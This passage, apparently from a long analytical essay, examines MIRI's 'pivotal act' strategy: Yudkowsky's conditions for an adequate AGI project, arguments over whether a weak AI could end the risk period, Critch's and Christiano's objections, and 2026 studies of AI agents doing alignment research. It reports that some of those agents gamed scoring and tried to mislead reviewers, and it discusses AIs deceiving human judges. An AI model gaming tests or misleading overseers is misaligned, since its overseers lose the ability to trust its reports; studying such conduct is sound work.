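4. A technology that removes the risk. MIRI thought several future technologies could do so, but that AGI would arrive before any of them, so somebody would have to use AGI to develop one in time.
5. Technological development by task AGIs. A project could have them automate a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs, as long as people can use early AGI safely at all. That depends on alignment.
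6. A minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities those jobs require. Aligning even this much would take time, and the developers would have to know what they were doing.
7. An operationally adequate project that is ahead of its competitors and understands its own system. Its developers must be able to explain which problem each part is working on, and to state and check every assumption on which safety rests. Many ways of building AI don't allow this.
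8. An early choice of designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most other designs to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last step. Its staff studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, hoping this would later let AGI developers recognise and choose an alignable design.

The plan puts a stable period before any permanent decision partly because deciding in a hurry is dangerous. People who launch a Sovereign have to settle its goals for the long-run future at the same moment as they save the world from their competitors, whereas a task AGI would let them deal with the competitors first. In a 2022 comment, a MIRI staff member still expected humanity to build something like coherent extrapolated volition eventually, during the stable period, but wanted the field to focus almost entirely on how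 to reach that period.

Another commenter questioned whether the limited job is easier. The commenter argued that "what this agent wants" is a natural idea that may have a short mathematical definition, while in an order to put a strawberry on a plate "without undesirable side effects", the phrase "undesirable side effects" covers a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has a list of human goals to copy, and that training can't easily supply one because an AI much cleverer than its human judges could fool them. He thought it would be far harder to train an AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes than to train one that accepts correction. Neither of them had a working method for either kind of AI.

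### Why minimal, and what readers misunderstood

MIRI wanted the AGI to be minimal because every extra capability is another thing to align and another way to fail. Some readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was advising developers to do the bare minimum of safety work before switching the system on. Bensinger replied in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, while also keeping its capabilities to a minimum. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than the developers intended.

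A reader asked whether a team could get by without solving some problem if it kept the system too small for the problem to appear. Bensinger thought a team that relied heavily on this with its first AGI would be in a really bad position. He wanted an AI that does not look for dangerous solutions, rather than one that looks for them and fails because it lacks the hardware. Another reader doubted that a minimal intelligence is possible. This reader argued that someone who understands arithmetic can build a perfect calculator, while someone who does not can only build a hopeless one, with nothing in between. If intelligence is similar, developers will have no minimal version to aim for. Yudkowsky believed that any AI able to do the job, even a minimal one, would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

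Others read the eight steps as MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, a natural misunderstanding given the institute's history and a mission that had recently included building one "as necessary". Bensinger explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was trying to clear up its own confusion about step 8, not to develop AGI, and hoped to share what it learned with leading developers. Since early 2017 its staff had thought AGI might come sooner than they had expected, which left less time for new developers to appear and made good relations with existing ones more important. They were already working on a research project with the AI company DeepMind. This was a considerable change from 2013, when Yudkowsky had little hope of helping somebody else's project, although he was talking about one that called for help at the last minute.

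The plan did not require a small team. MIRI wrote that anything from a Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI, depending partly on how much money early systems needed.

A chain like this can be the most likely good future and still be unlikely. If the favoured answer at each of five stages covers 70% of the good futures still under consideration, all five answers together describe only about 17% of good futures. MIRI acknowledged other routes, each less probable in its view but still worth some of the world's effort. The chain also doesn't show how probable a good future is.

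### What an adequate project needs

MIRI promised in 2017 to say more about the conditions for an adequate project. When a reader asked what had happened to the promise, Bensinger replied that some of the topics were sensitive and that staff had repeatedly failed to produce wording they felt comfortable publishing. Yudkowsky had in fact written the conditions down in November 2017, for an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. MIRI published the document, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, in May 2022 with light editing. In it, Yudkowsky graded each condition on a scale that starts with a token effort:

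| Condition | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Researchers can decline to publish, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Even a major government can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
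| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit to something like coherent extrapolated volition in the long run, and to not harming humanity in the meantime |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't simply obey the boss | A technical lead with a proven ability to invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
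| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Trustworthy command depends on who can overrule the careful people. Yudkowsky worried about owners who think AGI will be friendly automatically, or who want to give it to everybody. He wrote that in December 2015 Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, apparently wanted to release the code of superhuman AI to the public. In an adequate project, the board would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the code.

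Secrecy and the lead depend on each other. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year after building an AGI, the project would be unable to align it well enough for even the smallest job that would stop everyone else. During that year, anyone with the code could strip out the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project can spend the year on safety only if its nearest competitor is more than a year behind. He therefore set the minimum lead at one year and called two years adequate.

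A leak would immediately erase the project's lead. If several governments stole the code, Yudkowsky thought it extremely likely that the world would end, because at least one of them would fail to realise that alignment was needed and each would fear the others. Stolen ideas would be nearly as bad. He guessed that somebody with the project's key insights could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. If the time fell in the same proportion, a competitor two years behind would need only about ten weeks.

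For this reason he wanted staff screened the way a government screens people for secret work, guards in the server room, and no connection between the AGI's computers and the outside world. He also warned against merging a project that has strict secrecy with a more open one, because the result would be a secretive group inside an open organisation, which he did not consider adequate. A commenter pointed out that guards can't stop researchers from resigning and using what they have learned at a competitor or a company of their own.

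Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest condition to meet, because people who lack it may not be able to tell who has it. People with only ordinary caution may fail to recognise thinking that goes a level deeper than their own, and people who see no danger can't distinguish useful paranoia from empty talk about risk. He thought written instructions would not solve this, because some of the ideas in them would prove wrong and somebody would have to notice before the disaster. He believed that in practice success required trusting him or Soares, though he did not rule out a project led by Christiano. He suggested looking for more such people among brilliant young computer security researchers. Outsiders had no good way to check his judgement, and by his own argument, a funder without the right mindset might not be able to tell whether he was correct.

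The commitment to the common good matters because the project's operators would still hold great power after ending the immediate danger. Yudkowsky did not expect the first task AGI to be strong enough to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AGI project closely. The monitoring would be so demanding that it would be simpler and safer to do any further work on their own system. This would give them a veto over everything people might want to do with superhuman AI, including enhancing human intelligence and building an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. If they used it badly, he wrote, nearly all the value of the future could be lost for good. His example was a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth decided that minds running on computers are not people.

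The stable period therefore postpones the decision about humanity's future, but the operators gain the power to block that decision on the day their AGI succeeds. Yudkowsky asked them for moral humility that affects what they do, including a willingness to hold back from many things they think are good ideas. He did not describe any outside body that could hold them to it.

He considered involving governments but mostly thought it would make things worse. He thought military-grade security would be excellent, but found it hard to see how a project could get it from any organisation that could also be trusted with command. He would have welcomed protection from the government of Iceland if it suddenly understood the danger, but he thought that trying to arrange this would probably do harm. The top level of his scale, labelled "unrealistic", is a single worldwide Manhattan Project with vastly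 more computing power than anyone else and ten extra years to spend on alignment. He thought wiser civilisations would do it this way, but he advised against even trying on Earth. He expected the attempt only to produce a more dangerous competitor with no idea of alignment, and he dreaded what the likely commanders would do with an AGI that obeyed them, naming Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and the United Nations Security Council as examples.

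A month later MIRI told its donors that a multinational collaboration might develop AGI. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's document, which describes whom he would trust with AGI rather than who might build it. Donors who read only MIRI's public document would not have learned how little he wanted governments involved.

In that appeal MIRI also wrote that it knew of no project that met all the conditions, though it could see ways for some to reach them. Yudkowsky, who had been known to complain that "there is no good guy group in AGI", wrote more strongly in his own document that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join, nor any that came close. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for a sufficient lead. OpenAI seemed to him further behind on several conditions, and although its safety research was better, he did not think it applied to serious AGI.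 If DeepMind closed off its research, secured it, put it under trustworthy command and somehow acquired the right mindset, he guessed it might be possible to save the Earth.

### The setback of 2020

MIRI could do little about other people's boards and server rooms, but it could work on the designs in step 8. In 2017 it began a new line of research alongside its older mathematical work and started hiring software engineers. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. They were looking for a new basis for AI whose workings people could understand from the start. MIRI kept most of the work secret to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner.

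In December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it stopped treating the work as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep concentrating on it. He did not know whether the cause was how they had gone about it, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Because most of the research was unpublished, outsiders could not judge this either.

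Lack of money does not seem to have been the reason, since MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times its 2017 budget. Soares mainly complained that the work moved too slowly, given how near AGI seemed and how hard alignment seemed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the institute was scaling back the work and looking for new approaches with better odds.

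The failure did not show that an alignable design was impossible, and Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory. But MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups. Even if an adequate project had existed in December 2020, they would have had no design to recommend to it.

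## Why the act was thought to need a dangerous AI

MIRI wanted the AGI in its plan to do as little as possible, but Yudkowsky thought that even a minimal one would be able to kill everybody. If so, a project cannot escape the alignment problem by keeping its AI weak. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, the list of 43 arguments that he published in June 2022 after several failed attempts, by his own account, to write something better organised. The arguments about pivotal acts fit together like this:

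1. Soon after one group can build an AGI that destroys the world, others can too.
2. The first group therefore has to stop the others while it still has few rivals. If it builds a safe AI and leaves them alone, one of them will build a fatal one.
3. Stopping them takes great power, because they will resist and are roughly as capable as the group that wants to stop them. If people could do it without AGI, they could do it now.
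4. An AI with that much power is not safe through weakness. It has to find plans that its operators could not have found, and the same abilities would let it kill everyone.
5. So there is no pivotal weak act, meaning a task that is easy enough for a harmless AI and yet big enough to prevent anyone else from destroying the world.

Critch took up the last claim later that month, when he argued for a process by many institutions instead.

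A weak AI, in this sense, is one that could not do great harm even if its goals were wrong. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is very safe in this way, but that building a sponge does not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Arbital gives the example of an AI confined so tightly that it can only produce proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it. Such an AI might well be safe, but nobody had thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Arbital also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that would not reduce the danger.

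Yudkowsky thought any AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act would be dangerous, for several reasons. An AI that learns one task also becomes able to do similar ones, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. A team cannot let its AI fail a thousand times at a pivotal act before it succeeds, so the AI's skill and good behaviour must both carry over from safe exercises to a very different real task. People also cannot check the plan beforehand, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be weaker than they are in that subject. He compared an AI this powerful to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it.

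He would have accepted an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that stopping other developers takes more power than anyone now has. This is plausible when one AI company tries to stop another, but a government is far stronger than the companies on its territory. The governments of the countries that make advanced chips could close the factories without any new technology, but they lack the will and an agreement with each other. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his low opinion of governments as well as on facts about AI. Someone who thinks governments might act will look for an AI that helps persuade them, which could need much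 less power than one that overcomes all resistance.

### Burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a big enough task was burning all the world's GPUs, but he did not think anyone with a powerful AGI should do it. Microscopic machines would have to find every chip in an open and very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knew of was too shocking for polite discussion, and he expected this to remain true. If anyone condemned him for proposing to burn GPUs, he could answer that it was only a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He admitted that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest sufficient act and so the right one to choose, and he could no longer deny advocating it.

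He used the example mainly to test other people's proposals, asking how each could help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He wrote that many clever proposals failed because the system either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could. The test depends on how accurate his estimate of the required power is, however, and *AGI Ruin* does not name the act he would really have chosen, so readers cannot check how much less power that act would take.

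### Fifty researchers with centuries to think

Arbital describes a less destructive act. In it, developers have an AI that cannot model human minds in any detail but can build machines out of individual molecules. They order it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers, at high speed and with as little error as possible. They use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

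In one calendar month, each of the fifty does 10,000 months of work, or about 830 years, for a combined total of nearly 42,000 years. Half a million ordinary researchers would put in the same number of hours in that month, but they would not have eight centuries to build on each other's ideas. Meanwhile, a rival project would advance by one month. This advantage applies only to thinking, though. If the researchers needed to train an AI for thirty days on ordinary computers to test a theory, each of them would experience the wait as 820 years.

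Copying the researchers would not save the world by itself, because they would still have to solve alignment and might fail. Arbital still counts it as pivotal because they would have practically unlimited time to check their work, without having to keep up with everyone else. This could make the difference between losing nearly all the value of the future and keeping it.

Bensinger preferred this kind of act to melting GPUs. Replying to Critch in 2022, he imagined thousands of fast copies of humanity's best thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a huge scale. He wanted people to look for more acts like it that would be less destructive and, more importantly to him, easier to align.

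That year, a MIRI staff member similarly advised the companies building the most capable AI to list the acts that would be enough to end the acute risk period and choose the one that is easiest to align. This is probably the act that requires the least thinking from the AI, which is not always the one that looks least alarming. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI becomes more dangerous when it searches every field of knowledge for a way to reach its goal. He wanted it to do so rarely, where programmers could see it, and only with their permission.

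By that standard, the uploading plan is too dangerous to count as a pivotal weak act, even though it leaves other people's property alone. It requires an AI that can design molecular machines and has permission to build them, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a system that could kill everyone if its makers got alignment wrong.

It might also gain less time than the arithmetic implies. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Thomas Cederborg imagined a group of people who keep making themselves more intelligent with a treatment, trying each new version on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that copies them into a computer, permanently removes the threat from every other project and keeps them all sane. A majority can vote to launch a Sovereign or, as a safeguard in case a treatment goes wrong, to take away some members' votes.

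The most recently treated members then realise that the treatment has changed their values. They want to launch a Sovereign before the others notice, because the others may disenfranchise them. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They talk the others into immediately using a well-known proposal for the Sovereign's goals, in which nobody has found a flaw. The group hurries because of its internal politics, even though it had as much time as it wanted.

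Cederborg thought this could be worse than extinction, because a proposal can have a terrible flaw that nobody has noticed. For years, nobody noticed that one published version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a Sovereign, gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. Knowing how to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal may not help much in judging whether the goal is good.

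The story is unlikely in that exact form because it needs many things to happen together. Cederborg offered it as one example of a general problem, and he gave a more ordinary one in which a shrinking majority of voters launches its favourite AI before it loses its majority. The problem is serious for the uploading plan because fifty people who live through eight centuries in a month have plenty of time to change their minds and form factions, and outsiders would have almost no time to notice. A rule against launching anything for a fixed period would help if the limited AI enforced it.

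In the original title of his essay, Cederborg said that a pivotal act might not buy much time. A commenter objected that an act is, by definition, pivotal only if it buys ample time. Another reader replied that Arbital's example of fifty researchers counts as a pivotal act even though the researchers might fail. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because he did not want to imply that launching the limited AI had been good.

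### Whether one act has to do everything

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano was not much more confident in governments than Yudkowsky was. He agreed that there might be no fire alarm for AGI, and that the world might respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if everyone accepted the danger. He also agreed that refraining from building powerful AI would take a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer.

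But he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, because no single act has to end the danger. Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate what unaligned AI might do. They could also take the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. Each of these would make the risky period shorter or safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% in the first year. If it stays at 10% a year, humanity has about a 12% chance of surviving for twenty years. If many separate improvements, none of them decisive, halve the risk every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. But if the risk stops falling at 2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is only 13%. Gradual measures can therefore replace a pivotal act if they keep pushing the risk towards zero. Yudkowsky expected them to stall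 well before that, because anyone who ignored them could still build an AI that causes a catastrophe.

Christiano also argued that a company powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could impose whatever else it liked, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. He accepted that winning such restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. He argued that preferring the AGI route required extreme confidence about the details of politics, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about government to justify it. This is a strong point against choosing a pivotal act as the main plan, because the act requires solving alignment, which Yudkowsky himself thought nobody was on course to do.

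They also disagreed about how AI would achieve great things. Christiano expected systems to learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. A project could then achieve something enormous without any one AI making a leap that nobody understood. He added that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it, so people might safely use ideas they could not have had themselves.

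Later in 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with each item on Yudkowsky's list, speaking for themselves, not the company. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among those they disagreed with most. Of the five ratings that came with comments, one was "mostly agree", two were "unclear" and two were "disagree". The team agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but not that a few people have to do it alone with one discrete act. One member thought that most of the world would oppose building such an ambitious AGI, and that people representing this majority could get its builders to stop.

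Opinion was more divided on whether a weak act exists. Three of the four people who commented agreed with Yudkowsky that none does, but each attached a condition. One agreed if "pivotal act" means a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole situation, another if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from ever coming into existence, and the third with caveats about cooperation. The fourth thought some technical solutions might not need a very capable general agent. In comments on neighbouring items, some of the team suggested that limited AI could help people cooperate. Eight colleagues are a small sample, and they all worked for an employer that was trying to build AGI. The conditions they attached are more informative than how many of them agreed, because they show that much of Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from how he described the task.

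### Alignment research as a weak act

The best candidate for a pivotal weak act is using an AI to do alignment research. Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers counts as pivotal because of the research they would do. If an AI too weak to take over the world could do comparable work, that should count too. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would start generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting improvements well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky expected useful help only from systems that were already dangerous.

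Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and then tried again.

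The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. It combined several tests using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to suggest ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the agents did no better when they started with a human idea, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared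 with $150 for a person.

A weak act would need a weaker AI to make a stronger one safe, and one of their experiments comes closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on a simulated audit of the ten faults to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

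These results support Christiano's prediction about timing, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. Yudkowsky's argument concerns faults that nobody could have built a test for in advance, because he expected many of the problems of superintelligence to appear only once an AI is dangerous. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents need a test to work towards. They also warn that some faults may show up only after an AI has worked for days, which would make research on them much slower.

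The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. The researchers caught these attempts and used none of the methods as their final result. They note that the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more determined to score well might tamper with the scoring.

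When no test exists, someone has to judge the research by reading it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, but conditions were favourable, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements and *TASTE* kept only judgements held with strong confidence. Experts in AI safety still disagree about which ideas are worth trying, even though checking work may be easier than producing it in most fields, as Christiano argued.

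*IdeaTaste* (2026), a broader test, supports the same conclusion. Researchers had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals using only work published up to 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The agents found many of the right directions but were much worse than human communities at turning them into concrete approaches. The test covered subjects such as code generation, not alignment, and a proposal is rated poor if it differs from what people did, even if it is better. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) are building tests for the kind of argument philosophers use, because many of the tasks AIs would have to do to manage AI risk offer no practical way to learn from experiment.

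Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He agreed that there is some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over, because their earlier good behaviour might not continue. But he thought researchers could already make progress by trial and error on the underlying problems, such as supervising systems cleverer than people and understanding what happens inside them. If he is right, weak AIs can do much of the work before AIs become that powerful, though nobody can confirm until then that it was enough.

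Even a complete solution to alignment would not meet Yudkowsky's demand that somebody stop the other projects. An alignment method protects people only from AI built by developers who use it. If the method needs only a few thousand training examples, most companies would have little reason to refuse it, and governments could reasonably require it. But a developer who saw no danger could still leave it out, and on Yudkowsky's assumptions one such developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

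## The case against planning a pivotal act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argued that a company planning to shut down everyone else's AI makes the world more dangerous in the years before it has AGI, while it is still hiring staff and dealing with competitors, even if it never carries out the plan. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, is about what somebody with an aligned AGI would have to do.

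Critch objected to force, which he defined broadly as anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A company could hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It could also demonstrate such a power to competitors and threaten to use it unless they stopped. His least obvious example was a mass media campaign, generated by an AGI, that leads a court or regulator to shut competitors down. He counted this as sabotage even though nobody breaks anything.

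### The costs of holding the intention

A company planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expected such employees to distrust neighbouring institutions and to be bad at working with them in good faith. Those institutions would then stop wanting to help.

Critch also expected trouble inside the company. As it grows, some employees leave for other institutions, new ones join, and the staff no longer all know each other. A new employee who doubts the plan may sound like an outsider, and colleagues start to wonder who will defect. If the team does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Critch thought it would be hard to stop such a team from doing something rash.

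Planning a pivotal act would also change how competitors behave. If the winner is going to close every other project, coming second is worth nothing, so each company has more reason to take risks to come first. Each also wants the chance to try its own ideas about alignment. Former employees would tell other companies about the plan, and staff there might fear being injured if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch thought frightened people would race harder and take less care.

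If Critch is right, the plan undermines itself. Yudkowsky's adequate project needs secrecy and a lead of one or two years, and Critch predicted that the secret would leak through staff turnover and that competitors would speed up when they heard it. These were predictions, without an example of a company that had tried such a plan, and by his own account the successful companies (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not seem to intend a pivotal act.

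A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the intention to perform a pivotal act would speed up the race much, because companies already had enough reasons to hurry. This is a good point about speed, but it is weaker about trust, because companies that compete for customers can still share safety research or agree to slow down together. A company that expects a competitor to destroy its computers has good reason to refuse both.

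The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a compromise. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that if well-meaning people happened to find themselves with an AI that could stop all the others, they should probably use it. They would have just learned that AGI was arriving, that it was very powerful, and that regulation had been too weak to stop even them. He did not think such a norm would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will do so whatever the norm is, and well-meaning teams should be equally happy for another well-meaning team to win.

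The compromise works only if the teams agree about who is well-meaning. A company that endorses the norm is announcing that it will shut down its competitors if it ever can, and competitors who distrust it will see that as a threat. Alexander also asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased when they weighed the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. Even without such a bias, if several teams face the choice and their errors are random, the first to act will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger of its own AI.

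Another commenter complained that Critch's post would cause the harm it warned about by drawing outsiders' attention to these intentions in a very negative light. The complaint has some merit if the harm comes from fear. But keeping quiet helps only while the plan stays secret, and people were already joking at public events about melting chip factories. Critch wrote partly to discourage these jokes, because they could terrify anyone who did not realise the speaker was exaggerating.

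### People who wrongly thought they were racing

A team considering a pivotal act has to judge how close its competitors are. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two groups of brilliant, well-meaning people who badly misjudged how close a rival was.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and they saw no reason why Germany would lose its lead. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a serious attempt. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.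 The Americans carried on, spending 0.4% of GDP on their project in its peak year, and tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Belfield thought it plausible that the mistaken belief that Germany was racing for a bomb had brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

The second group worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Daniel Ellsberg, later a famous whistleblower, first went there in 1958. According to secret intelligence estimates, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that first summer and did not join RAND's generous pension scheme, because he doubted he would live to collect from it. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles,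 all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Belfield guessed that the American rush had brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by around five years.

Learning the truth did not end either race. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the atomic project, heard in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist. One of Belfield's readers also concluded from Rotblat's case that people who have invested heavily in a project are much less likely to drop it when the reason for it disappears.

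Secrecy bears most directly on the pivotal act, because Yudkowsky's adequate project has to hide its work and still be sure of its lead. If every serious project hid its work, none could tell whether its nearest competitor was two years behind or two weeks. A nervous team might assume two weeks and act before its AI was safe. Belfield suggested looking for evidence first, such as whether a rival's best researchers have stopped publishing, where the large computers are and how much governments are spending.

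Some readers thought Belfield was judging with hindsight. One argued that the scientists were right to hurry because there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed that their decision was defensible at the time, and said that this was exactly why better information in 1942 would have been valuable. Another reader objected that he had based his lessons on two cases that fitted them and passed quickly over those that did not. For example, the United States had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

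Belfield answered that he had not tried to establish which mistake is more common. He wanted researchers who felt pressed to join a race to remember Szilárd and Ellsberg and check whether the race was real. He also gave other examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 in response. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 such bombers. In the 1970s the Soviets wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. They cheated on it themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already ended the American one.

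The cases show that expert groups can be wrong about a rival for years, with serious consequences. They don't show that a team with AGI would be more likely to overestimate its competitors than to underestimate them, and a team that underestimated them would wait too long. The cases also concern governments that worked in secret. AI companies in 2022 published research and sold products, so the competition between them was clearly real, but it was much harder to know how close any of them was to AGI. Belfield agreed with a reader who concluded that people should avoid planning around pivotal acts, and that AI laboratories should not excuse their own research by assuming that somebody else is closer to AGI.

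### When the intention would pay

Critch listed the drawbacks of intending to perform a pivotal act without comparing them with what the act might achieve, and a commenter on LessWrong criticized him for this. The commenter thought a team that aimed to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one that aimed for joint action by the major governments, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch replied that people who study only the act ignore the damage done during the years of preparation.

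A simple calculation can include both. The numbers here are only an illustration. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives if nobody holds the intention, and *p* the chance that the act succeeds, in which case humanity certainly survives. If the act does not succeed, the chance of survival is *s* − *h*, where *h* is the harm from fear, racing and botched attempts. With the intention, the overall chance of survival is

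*p* + (1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*)

and this is greater than *s* only if

*p* > *h* / (1 − *s* + *h*).

Suppose *h* is 3 percentage points. The threshold is then 0.03/0.98, or about 3%, for a pessimist who puts *s* at 5%, and 0.03/0.23, or about 13%, for an optimist who puts *s* at 80%. The optimist needs better odds because a successful act would make a difference only in the one case in five where humanity would otherwise die out.

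A fixed *h* understates the gap between the two, since 3 percentage points is more than half of the pessimist's hope and a small part of the optimist's. If the intention instead removes a tenth of each one's chance, the thresholds become about 0.5% for the pessimist and 29% for the optimist.

The harm is also limited, because *h* cannot exceed *s*. The threshold is highest when the two are equal, and it then equals *s*. So anybody who thinks the act is more likely to succeed than humanity is to survive without it should favour the intention, however much harm it does. The LessWrong commenter seems to have held roughly this view, which explains why Critch's list of harms made so little impression. Critch could have changed the commenter's mind only by showing that *p* was lower or *s* was higher.

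Other readers gave reasons to think *p* was low. One asked what the team would do the day after it melted the world's GPUs, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat armies, and would then have to govern the world or win over those who did. A defender conceded that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making more.

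A reader who had built hardware and software compared the task with Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which machines they were attacking, yet by the reader's estimate they destroyed only about 10% of them. A team that wants to end the danger has to stop every competitor, including those with spare chips in a warehouse and offline backups. The reader accepted that a superintelligence would think of better plans, but expected it to need months or years to get factories built before it could carry them out.

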